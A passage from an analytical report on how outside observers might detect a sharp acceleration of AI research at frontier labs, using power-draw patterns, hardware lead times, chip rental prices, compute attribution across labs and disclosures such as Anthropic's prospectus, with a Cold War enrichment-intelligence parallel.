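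Companies are also learning to remove the swings in power use. Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia addressed the problem in a 2025 paper, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that uses spare power to smooth the load, and reports that it completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale cluster. *EasyRider* describes rack-level hardware that makes the remaining changes in demand on the grid gradual. A steady load is therefore weak evidence that a site isn't training a model, even if its operator has no interest in secrecy.

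Even without smoothing, the pattern would be an incomplete guide to research, because much of a lab's research compute can go to smaller experiments. If the 100,000 chips in the example ran 50 experiments of 2,000 chips each, the standard deviation of the site's power would be about 3.5 MW, compared with 25 MW for one large run. A lab that sped up its research by running many more small experiments could have steadier power use.

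### Research agents and customers

Customer use changes over hours rather than seconds. People ask more questions and write more code during the working day, so a site that mainly serves customers in one region should draw more power in the afternoon than at night. Hourly meter data could show this pattern, though it would be weaker at a site that serves several continents or whose operator fills quiet hours with other work.

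AI agents doing research also run inference, and their power use should look much like that of customers' agents from second to second. Research agents can run at any hour, so a growing number of them might show up as a rise in power use at night. Suppose customers use 90 MW of a site's capacity for 12 hours during the day and 50 MW for 12 hours at night. If the lab gives the idle 40 MW to research agents each night, the load becomes a flat 90 MW and the average rises from 70 to 90 MW.

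An outside observer could see the same pattern if the lab sold cheap overnight processing to customers. Customers also leave agents running overnight. As companies give AI agents longer tasks, customer demand may vary less over the day for reasons unrelated to the lab's research.

Holidays might offer a better test. If a site's power use barely fell on a day when customer traffic was known to drop by a third, something other than ordinary customer demand was probably keeping the chips busy. That could be research agents, a long training run or a backlog of customer jobs. The test would require hourly power data from a site whose users are known and a separate measure of customer traffic. Power data alone can't distinguish a research agent from a customer's agent, because both may run the same model on the same chips.

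### The Soviet enrichment plants

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts used electricity consumption to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching for nuclear weapons. Soviet plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through many porous barriers and takes enormous amounts of electricity. For a given technology, a plant's output was proportional to the power it consumed.

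Lowenhaupt, who worked in the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division, describes in *The Decryption of a Picture* how his colleague Charles Reeves estimated the power supply to plants in the Urals. In August 1958, Reeves found a photograph of the regional grid's control room in a Soviet magazine. Censors had taped over the names and meters on the wall display, but Reeves had once controlled Boston's power supply and recognized a hydroelectric station from how its lines were connected.

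Reeves worked out the rest of the network from there, using more than a hundred articles from Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned prisoners of war, and balloon photographs. By April 1959, he had estimated that the Verkh-Neyvinsk enrichment plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site three months later, and the images indicated that his estimate was only about 10 percent too high.

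Analysts who knew the plant's power supply still could not be sure how much uranium it could enrich. Bukharin writes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 American intelligence had reasonably accurate estimates of the power going into Soviet diffusion plants, but very uncertain estimates of how efficiently they used it. It had also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed and need far less electricity than diffusion. The Soviet Union had opened a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and completed an industrial one in 1964, both at the site whose power supply Reeves had estimated.

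A US intelligence estimate from 1964 considered significant Soviet production of enriched uranium by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion complex was so large. The analysts inferred from these visible plants, which used a lot of power, that the Soviet Union didn't have a better method. Soviet officials helped keep their centrifuges secret by not reacting when an engineer who had worked on the program patented a centrifuge design in the West.

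The full switch took decades. Bukharin (2004) reports in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* that by the time it ended, around 1990, electricity use had fallen about tenfold while enrichment capacity had grown two to three times, so each unit of electricity supported 20 to 30 times as much enrichment as before. Even with accurate data on power use, an analyst who applied the old ratio of enrichment to electricity would have underestimated capacity by the same factor.

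Better algorithms weaken the link between electricity and AI progress in a similar way. Research output depends on the electricity a lab uses, the computing its chips do per unit of electricity, and the research it gets from each unit of computing. An outsider may be able to estimate the first two but miss a large change in the third. That change could also come much faster than in the Soviet case if Ho's rough estimate of tenfold software progress a year is right.

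The parallel with Soviet enrichment has limits. Soviet power use eventually fell, which could have alerted an observer, whereas a lab with a better algorithm has strong reason to keep its chips running and do more research. Enrichment plants also made a single product, while data centers serve customers as well as researchers. On the other hand, AI labs release some of their models, which lets outsiders partly update their estimates of software efficiency after a delay. Some algorithmic gains also appear only in very large training runs, which still require a great deal of power.

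## How quickly each indicator would respond

Suppose research at a frontier lab speeds up sharply in month 0 and the lab's leaders want as much extra compute as they can get. They could move some of their own chips to research within hours, but building a new chip factory would take four or five years. Outsiders would learn about each step after a different delay.

| Response | When it adds compute | First public sign | When outsiders could see the sign |
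|---|---|---|---|
| Moving existing chips to research | Within days | Tighter limits or higher prices for customers | Within days, or never |
| Short-term rental | Within days if chips are free; 3 to 6 months in early 2026 | Chip rental prices, then the lab's accounts | A day to a month for prices; 1 to 4 months for accounts |
| Multi-year cloud contract | Under a year to 5 years | Announcement or securities filing | Days if announced, otherwise months |
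| Large chip purchase | About 6 months | Suppliers' sales and the buyer's capex | Months 7 to 10 |
| Large data center | 1 to 3.6 years after construction starts | Cleared land in satellite images | Weeks after clearing starts |
| Large power plant | 2 to 3 years | Permits and grid requests | Often before construction |
| Upgraded chip factory | About 2 years | The chipmaker's investment plans | 1 to 4 months after the decision |
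| New chip factory | 4 to 5 years | The chipmaker's investment plans | 1 to 4 months after the decision |

Epoch AI estimated most of these lead times in 2025. The figures in the last column are rougher and depend on how often each source publishes. Hyperscalers report their capex about a month after each quarter ends, so outsiders learn of a purchase one to four months after it happens. Anthropic's spending on short-term compute from July to September 2026 became public in early November.

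A satellite can photograph land cleared for a data center more than a year before the first chips run there. Outsiders can therefore see the slowest projects early, but a lab may use reassigned or rented chips for months before anyone outside finds out.

### Chips the lab already has or can rent

A lab can redirect new chips as well as old ones. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a lab gains 41 percent more compute every three months from orders it placed earlier. If it started with half its compute on research and put all the new compute there too, its research compute would grow by 83 percent in a quarter. In Gan's formula, that alone would make research about 35 percent faster. The lab wouldn't have to take any chips away from serving customers, and its total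 compute would grow as outsiders expected.

Customers might still notice, because their demand would keep growing while their share of the chips did not. The investor Tunguz quotes OpenAI's chief financial officer as saying in spring 2026 that the company was giving up projects for lack of compute. He also notes that Anthropic had limited its newest model to roughly forty organizations, which he attributes to both scarce capacity and security. An outsider couldn't tell from the restriction alone how much each reason mattered.

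Epoch AI estimates that renting compute takes almost no time, and Google Cloud has accepted some reservations as little as six hours ahead. But this speed applies only to rentals worth less than about $30 million. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $30 million every five hours.

Large rentals were much slower in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that half the providers the firm asked for just 64 older Nvidia chips had none left. The wait for newly installed Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, lasted from March into June or July, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A lab could still get a large block if another owner had one to spare. Anthropic, for example, rented all of the Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from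 SpaceX's AI division.

Getting compute quickly is expensive. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-center companies earn from contracts of different lengths. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, gets about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts at other companies bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. The contracts cover different chips and services, so the difference isn't only the price of speed. But a lab that pays two to four times the long-term rate clearly wants the compute soon, though it may want it to serve customers.

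Multi-year contracts can also deliver some capacity within a year. In April 2026, Anthropic expanded its deal with Amazon, aiming to have 1 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips running before the end of the year. Other capacity Anthropic has agreed to buy will not start until 2028 or later.

### From chip sale to operation

Epoch AI estimates a lead time of about half a year for a lab that needs tens of thousands of its own chips. Meta, for example, waited six months to add 10,000 chips to one of its research clusters.

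Chips may also sit unused for months after a supplier sells them. CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to install chips and begin earning revenue from customers. By late 2025, it said this took only weeks. The total delay can be longer because a supplier may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company receives them.

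Estimates of how much compute is in use depend heavily on the delay between chips being sold and starting to operate. Suppliers had sold chips equal to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the equivalent of about 16 million were operating if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. That difference is more than twice the compute that OpenAI was using at the time.

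Chip suppliers publish their sales a month or more after the quarter ends, when some of the chips are still waiting to be switched on. A jump in sales can therefore give outsiders early evidence of new computing capacity, although it is late evidence of the decision to buy. If cloud companies now install chips within weeks, sales figures mostly no longer provide this advance notice.

### Buildings, power plants and factories

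Among the sites that Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The fastest was Colossus 2, which its owner planned to bring to 1 GW in 12 months. Epoch AI now puts that milestone four months later than it first projected, so the actual time was probably closer to 16 months.

Companies open large sites in stages, so the first compute arrives before the whole site is finished. At Abilene, the first building looked finished 16 months after land clearing began, and the last two probably began operating 13 months after that. All these figures count from the start of construction, so they leave out the time a company spends choosing a site, raising money and applying for permits.

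Supplying power to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. Epoch AI says large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, but chose an estimate of two to three years because strong demand might clear some of the usual obstacles. Demand can also lengthen the wait. SemiAnalysis lists gas turbines among the products whose prices jumped in the AI boom of early 2026. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites an estimate that the world will need more than 60 GW of additional data-center capacity by the end of 2030 just to run the AI servers that suppliers expect to ship. A lab that ordered turbines in month 0 would have to compete for them with the projects building that capacity.

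Connecting to the grid has no predictable lead time, at least in Texas, where ERCOT has postponed its next review of connection requests while the state audits the queue.

A chipmaker can expand an existing factory in about two years. The machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the chipmaker then has to install them and raise the share of chips that work. Building a new factory takes two and a half to three years in the United States, and permits and preparation bring the total to four or five years.

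The chipmaker also has to believe that the demand will last. If it waits for several quarters of strong orders, the delay from month 0 grows by most of a year. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in a compute project's scale adds about a year to its lead time.

### Chip rental prices

Rental prices are the fastest public signal because a buyer in a hurry can bid them up before any new hardware exists. 吳 reports that S&P Global began publishing daily rental prices for four types of Nvidia chip in December 2026. SemiAnalysis publishes a monthly index of one-year H100 rental contracts, based on a survey of more than 100 market participants.

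*AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, also gives prices from the trading platform Ornn. In EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares completed transactions with advertised rates, and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives later prices.

| Date | Measure of H100 rental prices | Price per hour |
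|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis | $2.35 |
| Early August 2026 | Ornn | $2.69 |
| September 7, 2026 | Ornn | $3.28 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Transactions, EconoTimes | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised rates, EconoTimes | $3.53 |
| November 28, 2026 | Implied price, EconoTimes | $2.95 |

The rental price of the H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose by nearly 60 percent in the year to November 2026, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report. Most analysts had expected the price to fall as better chips arrived. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese business report, says that the price of renting a B200, one of the newer Blackwell chips, also rose between May and November. It rose most for immediate use, by 28 percent, compared with 22 percent on 12-month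 contracts and 14 percent on 24-month contracts.

The level of prices is much less certain than their direction. In mid-October, the posted H100 price was 29 percent higher than the transaction price. Providers often leave posted prices unchanged for long periods and then move them in one step, so SemiAnalysis considers the share of on-demand chips in use a better short-term indicator. It regards one-year contracts as the most sensitive sign of a tightening market.

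Combining different measures can produce a false surge. Tunguz put Blackwell rents at $4.08 an hour in the spring, while EconoTimes reported $9.52 for the B200 in late November. The price appears to have more than doubled between the two reports, but a single consistent series has risen only 28 percent since May.

### Why rents rise

Much of the demand in early 2026 came from customers. SemiAnalysis points to coding agents, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and tools that generate images and video. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold. If prices did not change, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple in a year, so prices have to rise or providers have to ration, whether or not any lab's research is accelerating.

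Some of the causes were unrelated to how much people use AI. Memory became so expensive in January that server makers raised their prices, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. According to 정, companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to the H100. Some analysts quoted by 星島日報 suspect that tighter credit also contributed, since it would make it harder for cloud companies to finance new chips and so limit supply.

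A single lab could still move the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Long contracts tie up most of the rest, so if either lab suddenly wanted an extra few percent of the world's compute, it would be bidding for a large part of what was available at short notice. But demand for a popular new coding tool could have the same effect.

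The market also showed signs of a surplus late in the year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. In *AI*, a newsletter that summarizes press reports, Parekh (2026) says that Anthropic had returned rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. If Anthropic did return chips, it did not necessarily need less compute, because a lab has good reason to return expensive short-term rentals when cheaper capacity becomes available under its long contracts.

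Token prices don't show whether research or customer demand is pushing up chip rents. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic made token prices plunge in 2026, while chip rents rose. Use of AI surged, but growth in customers' spending slowed sharply. An outsider who measured customer demand by spending might conclude that research must be pushing up rents, when customers were using far more tokens at lower prices.

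### How long an acceleration might last

A slow indicator is useful only if the acceleration is still under way when it responds. Davidson and Ho consider it possible but unlikely that software will improve 100,000-fold within a year. Ho estimates that software currently improves tenfold a year, so that would equal five years of progress at the current rate.

If progress were steady during that year, the lab would already have made two and a half years' worth of progress, about a 300-fold improvement, by the time a large chip order placed in month 0 arrived. Suppliers' sales figures would reveal the order between months 7 and 10. A data center that the lab started in month 0 would be ready at the end of the year at the earliest, and new power plants and chip factories would come too late. In practice, progress might start slowly and speed up, so more of it would remain when the first sales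 figures appeared.

A milder acceleration would give outsiders more time to notice it. If the pace of research doubled, five years of progress would take two and a half years. By then, chip purchases would have appeared in several quarterly reports and some new data centers would have opened. An acceleration that depended on additional hardware would also have to last long enough for that hardware to arrive, unless the lab had ordered it in advance.

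### When spending comes first

The table assumes that the response starts in month 0, which may be wrong because companies order hardware in advance. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called the boom "investment-led". He wrote that companies plan data centers years before they can use them, betting that each tenfold increase in investment will pay off as the last one did. He expected AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion a year by 2027, and a single training cluster costing over $1 trillion around 2030.

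So far, spending has grown faster than Aschenbrenner predicted. The four largest hyperscalers alone expect capex of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, though not all of it is for AI. Epoch AI estimated in May that AI capex worldwide would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. Aschenbrenner also expected the largest cluster of 2026 to have about a million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 passed that level in the middle of the year.

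His trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 million H100-equivalents, 68 times what Colossus 2 had in early December. If the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a site will reach that size in mid-2030. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster until about 2035.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2026 came largely from extending existing trends. He couldn't have known in 2024 how fast any lab's research would be moving two years later, yet his spending forecast was within about a factor of two. This suggests that most of the growth in 2026 would be a poor guide to whether research sped up that year. A sudden departure from the trend would be more informative, although higher prices and customer demand can also cause one.

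Epoch AI described more cautious investors, who pay for one step and wait to see what the resulting products earn before paying for the next. Spending would then lag behind research, and the time the lab took to turn its results into a product would add to the delay. If the lab kept its best model for internal use, investors might see no new revenue, and spending might not rise at all. The growth of capex since 2025 seems closer to Aschenbrenner's account, but investors could become more cautious.

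Buying ahead also leaves some companies with more servers than they need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that AI startups have been quietly trying to rent out servers. A lab doing this could support a sudden acceleration by taking its servers back, and the only outside sign might be that those servers were no longer for rent.

### Warnings within three, twelve and thirty-six months

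Within three months, outsiders would have rental prices, new restrictions on customers and any contracts a lab chose to announce. Prices are published most regularly, but they often jump: H100 rents rose by roughly 15 percent or more within a month at least three times between January and November 2026. If none of those jumps was related to research, the chance of one in an ordinary month is about 27 percent. Even if a research acceleration raised that to 50 percent, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.8. Such a jump is a reason to look for other evidence, such as whether usage limits tightened at one lab but not at its competitors.

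Within twelve months, chip sales, capex and the lab's compute bill could respond, and satellite images could show land clearing at new sites. An order placed in month 0 could appear in one or two quarterly reports by then, barely enough to distinguish a change of trend from an ordinary product cycle. Compute that came into use during the year would mostly reflect earlier decisions, so normal growth in operating capacity would be almost no evidence of whether research had accelerated.

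By month 36, most large data centers begun in month 0 would be running, along with some of the power plants and upgraded chip factories. A chip factory begun from scratch in month 0 would still be at least a year from opening. Observers could use the completed projects to confirm a long acceleration that needed more hardware, but not to detect a one-year burst in time, since it would have ended two years earlier.

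## Whose compute it is and what it is used for

An outsider who notices new computing capacity in time still has to work out which company is using it and for what.

### The frontier labs' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five frontier labs with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In September it published an estimate for each lab.

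| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent range | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its assumed share of Meta's chips |
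| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Known chips at two sites in Memphis |

The central estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 percent of the world's operating total if new chips take one quarter to come into use. If they take two quarters, the world total and the estimates for Google and Meta are all smaller, and the five labs' share is roughly 47 percent. The share is below half under either assumption, although in the second case a moderate error in the estimates could put it above half.

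Epoch AI suggests that the rest of the compute goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models, and AI for video, biology, and recommending posts and ads. These other uses make the world total a poor guide to what the labs are doing. If all five labs had wanted 20 percent more compute at the end of 2025, they would have needed another 1.2 million or so H100-equivalents, less than 8 percent of the operating total. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled that year, so an increase of that size would have been easy to miss.

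World totals may become more informative if a few companies come to own most of the compute. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. A surge in global chip sales would then mostly reflect demand from those two companies, but it would not show what they planned to use the compute for.

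The quality of the evidence about individual labs varies widely. The range for SpaceX's AI division is narrow because the company disclosed how many chips its two main sites contain. The figure for Anthropic depends on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025.

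Epoch AI offers possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips, or used chips that need more power for the same work. The sources may also have counted different things. As a check, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus held about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and a Mississippi site probably held another 200,000. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and Google TPUs elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

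### Dividing up Google's and Meta's chips

Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but its lab has to share it. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's compute for machine learning went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of that half still counts as DeepMind's, because the cloud business also sells access to Gemini, DeepMind's family of models. DeepMind's overall share is therefore a weighted average:

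DeepMind's share = (cloud share × DeepMind's part of it) + (internal share × DeepMind's part of it)

Google reported an even split between cloud and internal use, but didn't specify whether it was measuring chips, power or money. Epoch AI's central estimates are 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half, both of which are informed guesses. Together they give 46 percent (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) of the roughly 3.4 million H100-equivalents that Google had in operation, with a 90 percent range of 32 to 67 percent.

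Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports a cost item called "Alphabet-level activities" that gives a more direct view of research spending. It was $10.5 billion in 2024, $16.8 billion in 2025 and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet says the item mainly reflects shared AI research and development, but it also covers salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and it may leave out research tied closely to a product. Even so, a sudden jump in this item would be better evidence about DeepMind than a jump in Google's capex, which also pays for chips used by cloud customers.

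Some of Meta's chips support Meta Superintelligence Labs, and many run the recommendation systems that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes these systems. Epoch AI estimates that the lab uses just over half of Meta's own chips, with a 90 percent range of about 33 to 80 percent. Epoch AI calls the estimate rough because it relies partly on analysts' offhand remarks on a podcast.

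Within that range, the lab could have had between about 570,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents of Meta's own compute. Meta could in principle have moved the lab from the bottom of the range to the top, more than doubling its compute, without buying a chip. A change in that direction is plausible because Meta made frontier AI a much higher priority in late 2025. Moving chips from recommending posts to training language models would also not change Meta's capital spending, buildings or purchase contracts.

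### A data center that changed hands

A correct attribution of compute can quickly become wrong, as happened with Colossus 1 in Memphis. xAI built the site for its own models and filled it with about 230,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to some 276,000 H100s. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, along with part of the neighboring Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone added the equivalent of almost a quarter of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025, without any new building, chip order or power connection.

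How much of Colossus 2 the rental includes is unclear, but another contract allows a rough estimate. Google has agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips, probably equal to about 280,000 H100s, for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is about $3,300 a month per H100-equivalent. At the same price, Anthropic's payment would cover 380,000 H100-equivalents, about 100,000 more than Colossus 1 contains. The deals involve different chips and dates, so the true figure could easily be much higher or lower.

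SpaceX also rents chips to Reflection AI, a smaller model developer, for $150 million a month. Estimating how much compute SpaceX's own lab can use requires subtracting all three rentals from a total that is growing as Colossus 2 expands. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lab had around 1.1 million of the two sites' 1.4 million H100-equivalents after accounting for Anthropic's rental.

Google rents chips to Anthropic and will now rent chips from SpaceX. Even an outsider who knows the exact terms of the SpaceX deal has to guess whether those chips will serve DeepMind's researchers, Google's other products or its cloud customers.

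Analysts sometimes identify a user from what suppliers disclose about their largest customers. CoreWeave reported that two customers accounted for 45 and 20 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI infers that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. No other customer exceeded 10 percent, so Meta's large contract with CoreWeave could not have been running at more than about a third of its full rate. Analysts can use these disclosures to establish who pays for capacity and when a contract becomes a significant share of a supplier's revenue, but not what the customer does with the chips.

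### Subtracting what customers use

An outsider who knows a lab's total compute can try to find its research compute by subtraction, often called the residual method:

research compute = total compute − compute for customers

An outsider can estimate a lab's research compute by subtracting its customer use from its total, but the errors in both estimates carry over into the result. Suppose the outsider puts the total at 85 to 115 units and customer use at 20 to 45. Research compute could then be as low as 85 − 45 = 40 units or as high as 115 − 20 = 95. The lab could double its research compute from 45 to 90 units and stay within this range.

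Research compute reaches either extreme only if both estimates are as wrong as possible in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, they combine as √(15² + 12.5²), or about 19.5 units. Research compute would then probably lie between 48 and 87 units, and the top of that range is still 1.8 times the bottom.

Subtraction works worst when customers use most of the compute. If the total is again 85 to 115 units but customers use 70 to 95, subtraction gives a range of −10 to 45 for research. A negative amount is impossible, so the outsider learns only that research uses at most 45 units. Research use could have increased from 10 to 40 units without contradicting any of the estimates.

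Customer use is also hard to estimate. One approach multiplies the number of tokens a lab sells by the compute each token takes. Another starts from revenue, removes the profit margin and divides by the price of compute. Both depend on numbers that labs rarely publish and that can change quickly. If a lab halves the compute its model needs per token, the compute used for customers might fall from 40 units to 20. An outsider unaware of the change would still subtract 40 from the lab's total and miss 20 units that the lab could have given to research.

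Outside estimates of how fast a lab's research compute is growing are somewhat more reliable than estimates of its level. Suppose an outsider always overestimates a lab's total compute by 15 percent but estimates customer use correctly. The lab's true total grows from 100 to 160 units while customers keep using 40, so research compute doubles from 60 to 120. The outsider's estimate of research compute grows from 75 to 144, an increase of 92 percent, close to the true 100 percent. But errors in estimates of customer use probably don't stay constant, because models, prices and software all change within months.

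The compute that remains after subtraction also includes some that isn't used for research, such as idle chips, systems that check for misuse, and staff using the lab's models for office work. Analysts also have to decide how to count the compute that cloud companies use to serve a lab's models. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft serves its models, and Epoch AI estimates that this was about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, which may have been as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

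An analyst who counts such compute in the total but not in customer use will mistake it for research compute. The lab might not be able to reassign these chips to research, because the cloud company may control them.

OpenAI's total compute spending has grown faster than its spending on research compute. Its reported cloud bill rose about 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the research and development portion rose only 1.6-fold, from roughly $5 billion to $8 billion, so its share of the bill fell from nearly three quarters to about half. Epoch AI bases this split on reported figures, not audited accounts, but it is fairly clear that the share fell. An outsider who assumed that research spending grew as fast as the total would have greatly overestimated its growth.

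### What Anthropic has disclosed

If a lab publishes how its compute is split between research and development and serving customers, outsiders don't have to estimate the split by subtraction. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, partly discloses this split. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

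EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts revenue for the same six months at $16.286 billion. Serving customers therefore cost Anthropic less than $3 billion in compute, or less than 19 percent of its revenue. Fast-growing revenue can explain how Anthropic was able to pay for more chips, but most of the chips it paid for in those months were not serving customers, which weakens the common inference that customer demand accounts for compute purchases.

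The split is a six-month average, so Anthropic's research share could have changed a great deal between January and June without affecting it. The split also measures spending rather than compute. If one use relied more heavily on expensive short-term rentals, its share of spending would exceed its share of compute.

The split in the prospectus also doesn't show how the division of compute changed afterward. Anthropic's compute bill was about $5.6 billion in the second quarter and $9.9 billion in the third. Suppose customers accounted for 30 percent of the second-quarter bill, leaving $3.9 billion for research and other uses. The amount left over would have grown by about a quarter if customers' share rose to 50 percent in the third quarter, and doubled if it fell to 20 percent. These percentages are invented, but all are reasonable guesses for a company that was short of capacity and growing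 this quickly.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measurements of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that between July 13 and July 20, safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute and AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent.

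The 12 percent figure is more useful for detecting research acceleration because it concerns AI doing part of the work. If AI-driven research doubled from 12 to 24 percent of research compute, all other research would lose only 14 percent of its compute. Even a perfect measure of total research compute would not detect this change, and the split between research and customers would also stay the same.

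But compute is an imperfect measure of how much work AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a separate index that Anthropic built to measure this work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded how automated it was.

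By this index, AI led about 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. The index is weighted by tasks and the 12 percent compute figure by chips, so the two need not agree. An agent can use little compute to write the code for an experiment that may need thousands of chips to run. Anthropic similarly notes that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so 6 percent of the compute could support a larger share of the effort.

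A single week is too short to establish a trend. If a large training run finished on July 12, the shares for other work would have been unusually high the next week. A second snapshot would help, and so would outside checks. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. Their job would include monitoring measurements like these.

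### Measurements that labs could report

Anthropic chose its own measurements, and other labs might choose different ones. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that companies could adopt, and rate how feasible and commercially sensitive each would be. Four of them directly concern compute or how productively a lab uses it.

| Metric | What the company would measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
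|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | Compute for each stage of training, experiments, evaluation, internal inference and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given level of performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

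Data on how labs divide their compute among different uses would address the attribution problem most directly. Labs already track their compute closely to control costs and plan training runs, so the main difficulty is sorting it by purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could label each job as it reaches the chips, and another program could classify records of what internal agents did. The share of compute going to each purpose could still change for reasons other than automation, such as more efficient software or pressure from investors to serve more customers.

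Labs might also define the categories differently. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Running those attempts is both inference and part of training. A lab that counts them as internal inference could seem to have far more research agents than a lab that works the same way but counts them as training.

The capital share uses figures that companies already collect:

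capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

If AI takes over work from people, compute should make up a larger share of research spending (the capital share) and salaries a smaller one. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research compute in 2025 at about $8 billion out of $19 billion of research spending, a capital share of 42 percent. A 25 percent increase in the price of compute would raise it to 48 percent without any additional automation. A $3 billion increase in researchers' pay would lower it to 36 percent, even if AI was doing more of the work than before.

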